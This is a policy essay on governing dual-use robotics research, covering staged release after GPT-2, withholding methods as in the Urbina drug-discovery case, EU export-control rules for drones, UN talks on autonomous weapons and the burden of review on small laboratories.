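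When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but could not be aware of every threat. GPT-2 may have been of little use to criminals, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused the model without anyone noticing, and we can't tell which from one case.

The delay did not stop determined people from building the model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article, reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated GPT-2 in August, about six months into the nine-month delay. Some of the other groups also chose a staged release, so OpenAI's example influenced people outside the company.

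Robot controllers don't come in a series of sizes that a laboratory could release one at a time. A laboratory could first release a controller with a low top speed, but a user with the source code could remove the limit in minutes. It could also publish simulation code first and flight-tested code later. However, it would learn little about misuse during the pause, because investigators usually identify a weapon's software from recovered wreckage, which could take years.

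OpenAI's measurements would be easier to adopt. Its partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the third largest 6.07. The small gap between the top two made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest. A robotics laboratory could give two groups of students an unfamiliar drone, one group with the new controller and the other with a free autopilot, and time how long each takes to fly it in wind. Withholding the new controller would achieve very little if it saved only an afternoon, but a saving of three months would give the laboratory a reason to think about who should get it.

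### Withholding details, as a drug-discovery company did

Righetti and Boulanin cite a 2022 drug discovery paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues as an example of leaving out dangerous details. For a security conference, scientists at a small company changed their molecule-design software, which normally penalises toxicity, to reward it instead. In under six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The scientists made none of them. They described the experiment in general terms and withheld details of the method, which they made available during the review process.

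The same arrangement could work for a flight controller. A team could publish its equations and test results, let reviewers run the code in confidence, and otherwise share the code only with people who explain why they want it. Other researchers would find the results harder to reproduce, but reviewers could still catch mistakes. This arrangement suits high-risk flight software better than staged release because it doesn't require a series of smaller versions.

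Withholding works only while the missing part is hard to replace. The drug-discovery software resembled open-source programs and learned from public data, so a competent chemist could perhaps have repeated the experiment. Someone who knows how to train a flight policy can also do it with few resources. Turning a molecule into a weapon still takes a chemist and a laboratory, whereas a drone builder can load a controller and try it the same day. Withholding is therefore more worthwhile in robotics when the code does something new, but only against people who cannot write it themselves.

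von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, replied that the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons was unreasonable, since enough such agents already exist. The corresponding argument about drones is quite strong. Armies already have controllers that fly well enough for most attacks, so a better one adds less than its novelty suggests. It is weaker for legged machines such as humanoids, which still fall over too often for armies to rely on them.

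### What export law and funders already require

Export law already treats the ability to fly in strong wind as a sign of military usefulness. The EU's list of dual-use items, annexed to Regulation 2021/821, covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for between 30 minutes and an hour if they are designed to take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h or more (about 12.9 metres per second, slightly above the Mavic 3's wind limit). Drones that can fly for an hour or longer are listed regardless of how well they handle wind. Other entries cover some software and technology for developing or producing listed drones. The US list has an equivalent entry.

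A company that wants to export such a drone from the EU generally needs a licence. A researcher who publishes a gust controller usually doesn't, because two exemptions protect most academic work:

- Software and technology "in the public domain" are exempt. They must be available without restrictions on passing them on, apart from copyright.
- Basic scientific research is exempt if it mainly seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and not a practical result.

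US rules have similar exemptions for published information and fundamental research. A theorem in robust RL should qualify as basic research, but a controller tuned for a commercial drone probably wouldn't, so its developers would rely on the exemption for published information.

If a gated repository makes users promise not to share the code, the code is no longer in the public domain as export law defines it. A laboratory might then need a licence to send software for a listed drone to a colleague abroad, although it could have posted the same software publicly without one. A gate that only records who downloads the code and why might avoid this problem, but it would do less to prevent misuse. Societies that want laboratories to use gates should ask export authorities about this first.

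The European Commission has a guide to help applicants for research funding complete an ethics self-assessment. It covers weapons and misuse, as well as AI in general. Righetti and Boulanin find that such guidance is usually too general for robotics and little known among roboticists. Adding a few robotics examples to the guide would be an easy way to improve a procedure that applicants already have to follow.

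Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than ten years. On 21 November 2026, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement does not settle whether the new rules will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a campaigner for such rules, reports that Russian objections during the last night removed the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". All 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them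 can block a treaty. Even a binding treaty of this kind would regulate weapons and their use, and would probably not restrict the publication of flight controllers.

### Capture, cost and other people's code

Righetti and Boulanin worry that laboratories, companies or governments could use moderation as an excuse to close their research. A robot maker that sells its own software would gain if a society rated free alternatives as high-risk. Righetti and Boulanin also hope that self-regulation will make heavy-handed laws less likely. It might, but a government could just as easily copy the society's risk levels into its export rules.

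*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access to AI models in a staged release. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results. A similar board for robotics could include members from several countries, publish its reasons and hear appeals. It would still have trouble with military uses, because roboticists from Ukraine, Russia, China and the United States are unlikely to agree on which armies should have better interceptors.

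The rules would burden small laboratories most. Large companies and universities often have compliance staff, while a group of five may have nobody who knows export law. If two reviewers each spent half an hour assessing the risks of every paper at a conference with 4,000 submissions, the work would also take 4,000 hours of reviewers' time. If authors instead answered three factual questions (whether they are releasing code, whether it runs on a robot already on sale, and whether they have tested it outdoors) and only 3% answered yes to all three, reviewers could assess just those papers in 120 hours. Reviewers would miss some risky papers, but the questions are hard to misunderstand and a small group could answer them in a minute.

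The objection that others will publish anyway is stronger. The replications of GPT-2 show that withholding work can delay others only briefly, even when they have far less money than the original developer. A rule covering every large robotics conference would partly answer this objection, because researchers could no longer argue that rivals would publish at another one. But it would not apply to people who never submit papers, such as the hobbyists behind Betaflight and ArduPilot.

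Code-hosting websites could reach hobbyists, but strict rules there would affect millions of harmless projects. *Why I Believe Open Robotics* argues that publishing code is not the same as distributing robots, because physical systems have physical bottlenecks. That is a fair argument for humanoids, which are expensive and hard to build, but hardware is much less of a bottleneck for an FPV drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

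### Who could adopt the proposals

When Righetti and Boulanin wrote their paper, robotics had no dual-use research rules of its own and no preprint screening like biology's. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's magazine has since brought the roadmap to a wide audience, but this does not commit the society to carrying it out. The NeurIPS rules on safeguards and weapons research already resemble parts of the moderation and red-lines proposals, but they do not apply to drone software published at a robotics conference.

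The society could start with the proposals that need the least agreement. Righetti and Boulanin note that mandatory assessments may require a consensus that is hard to reach, while an award for good risk assessment would take very little administration. A register of misuse would take more work, but the people keeping it would only have to agree on what had happened, not on whether it was wrong.
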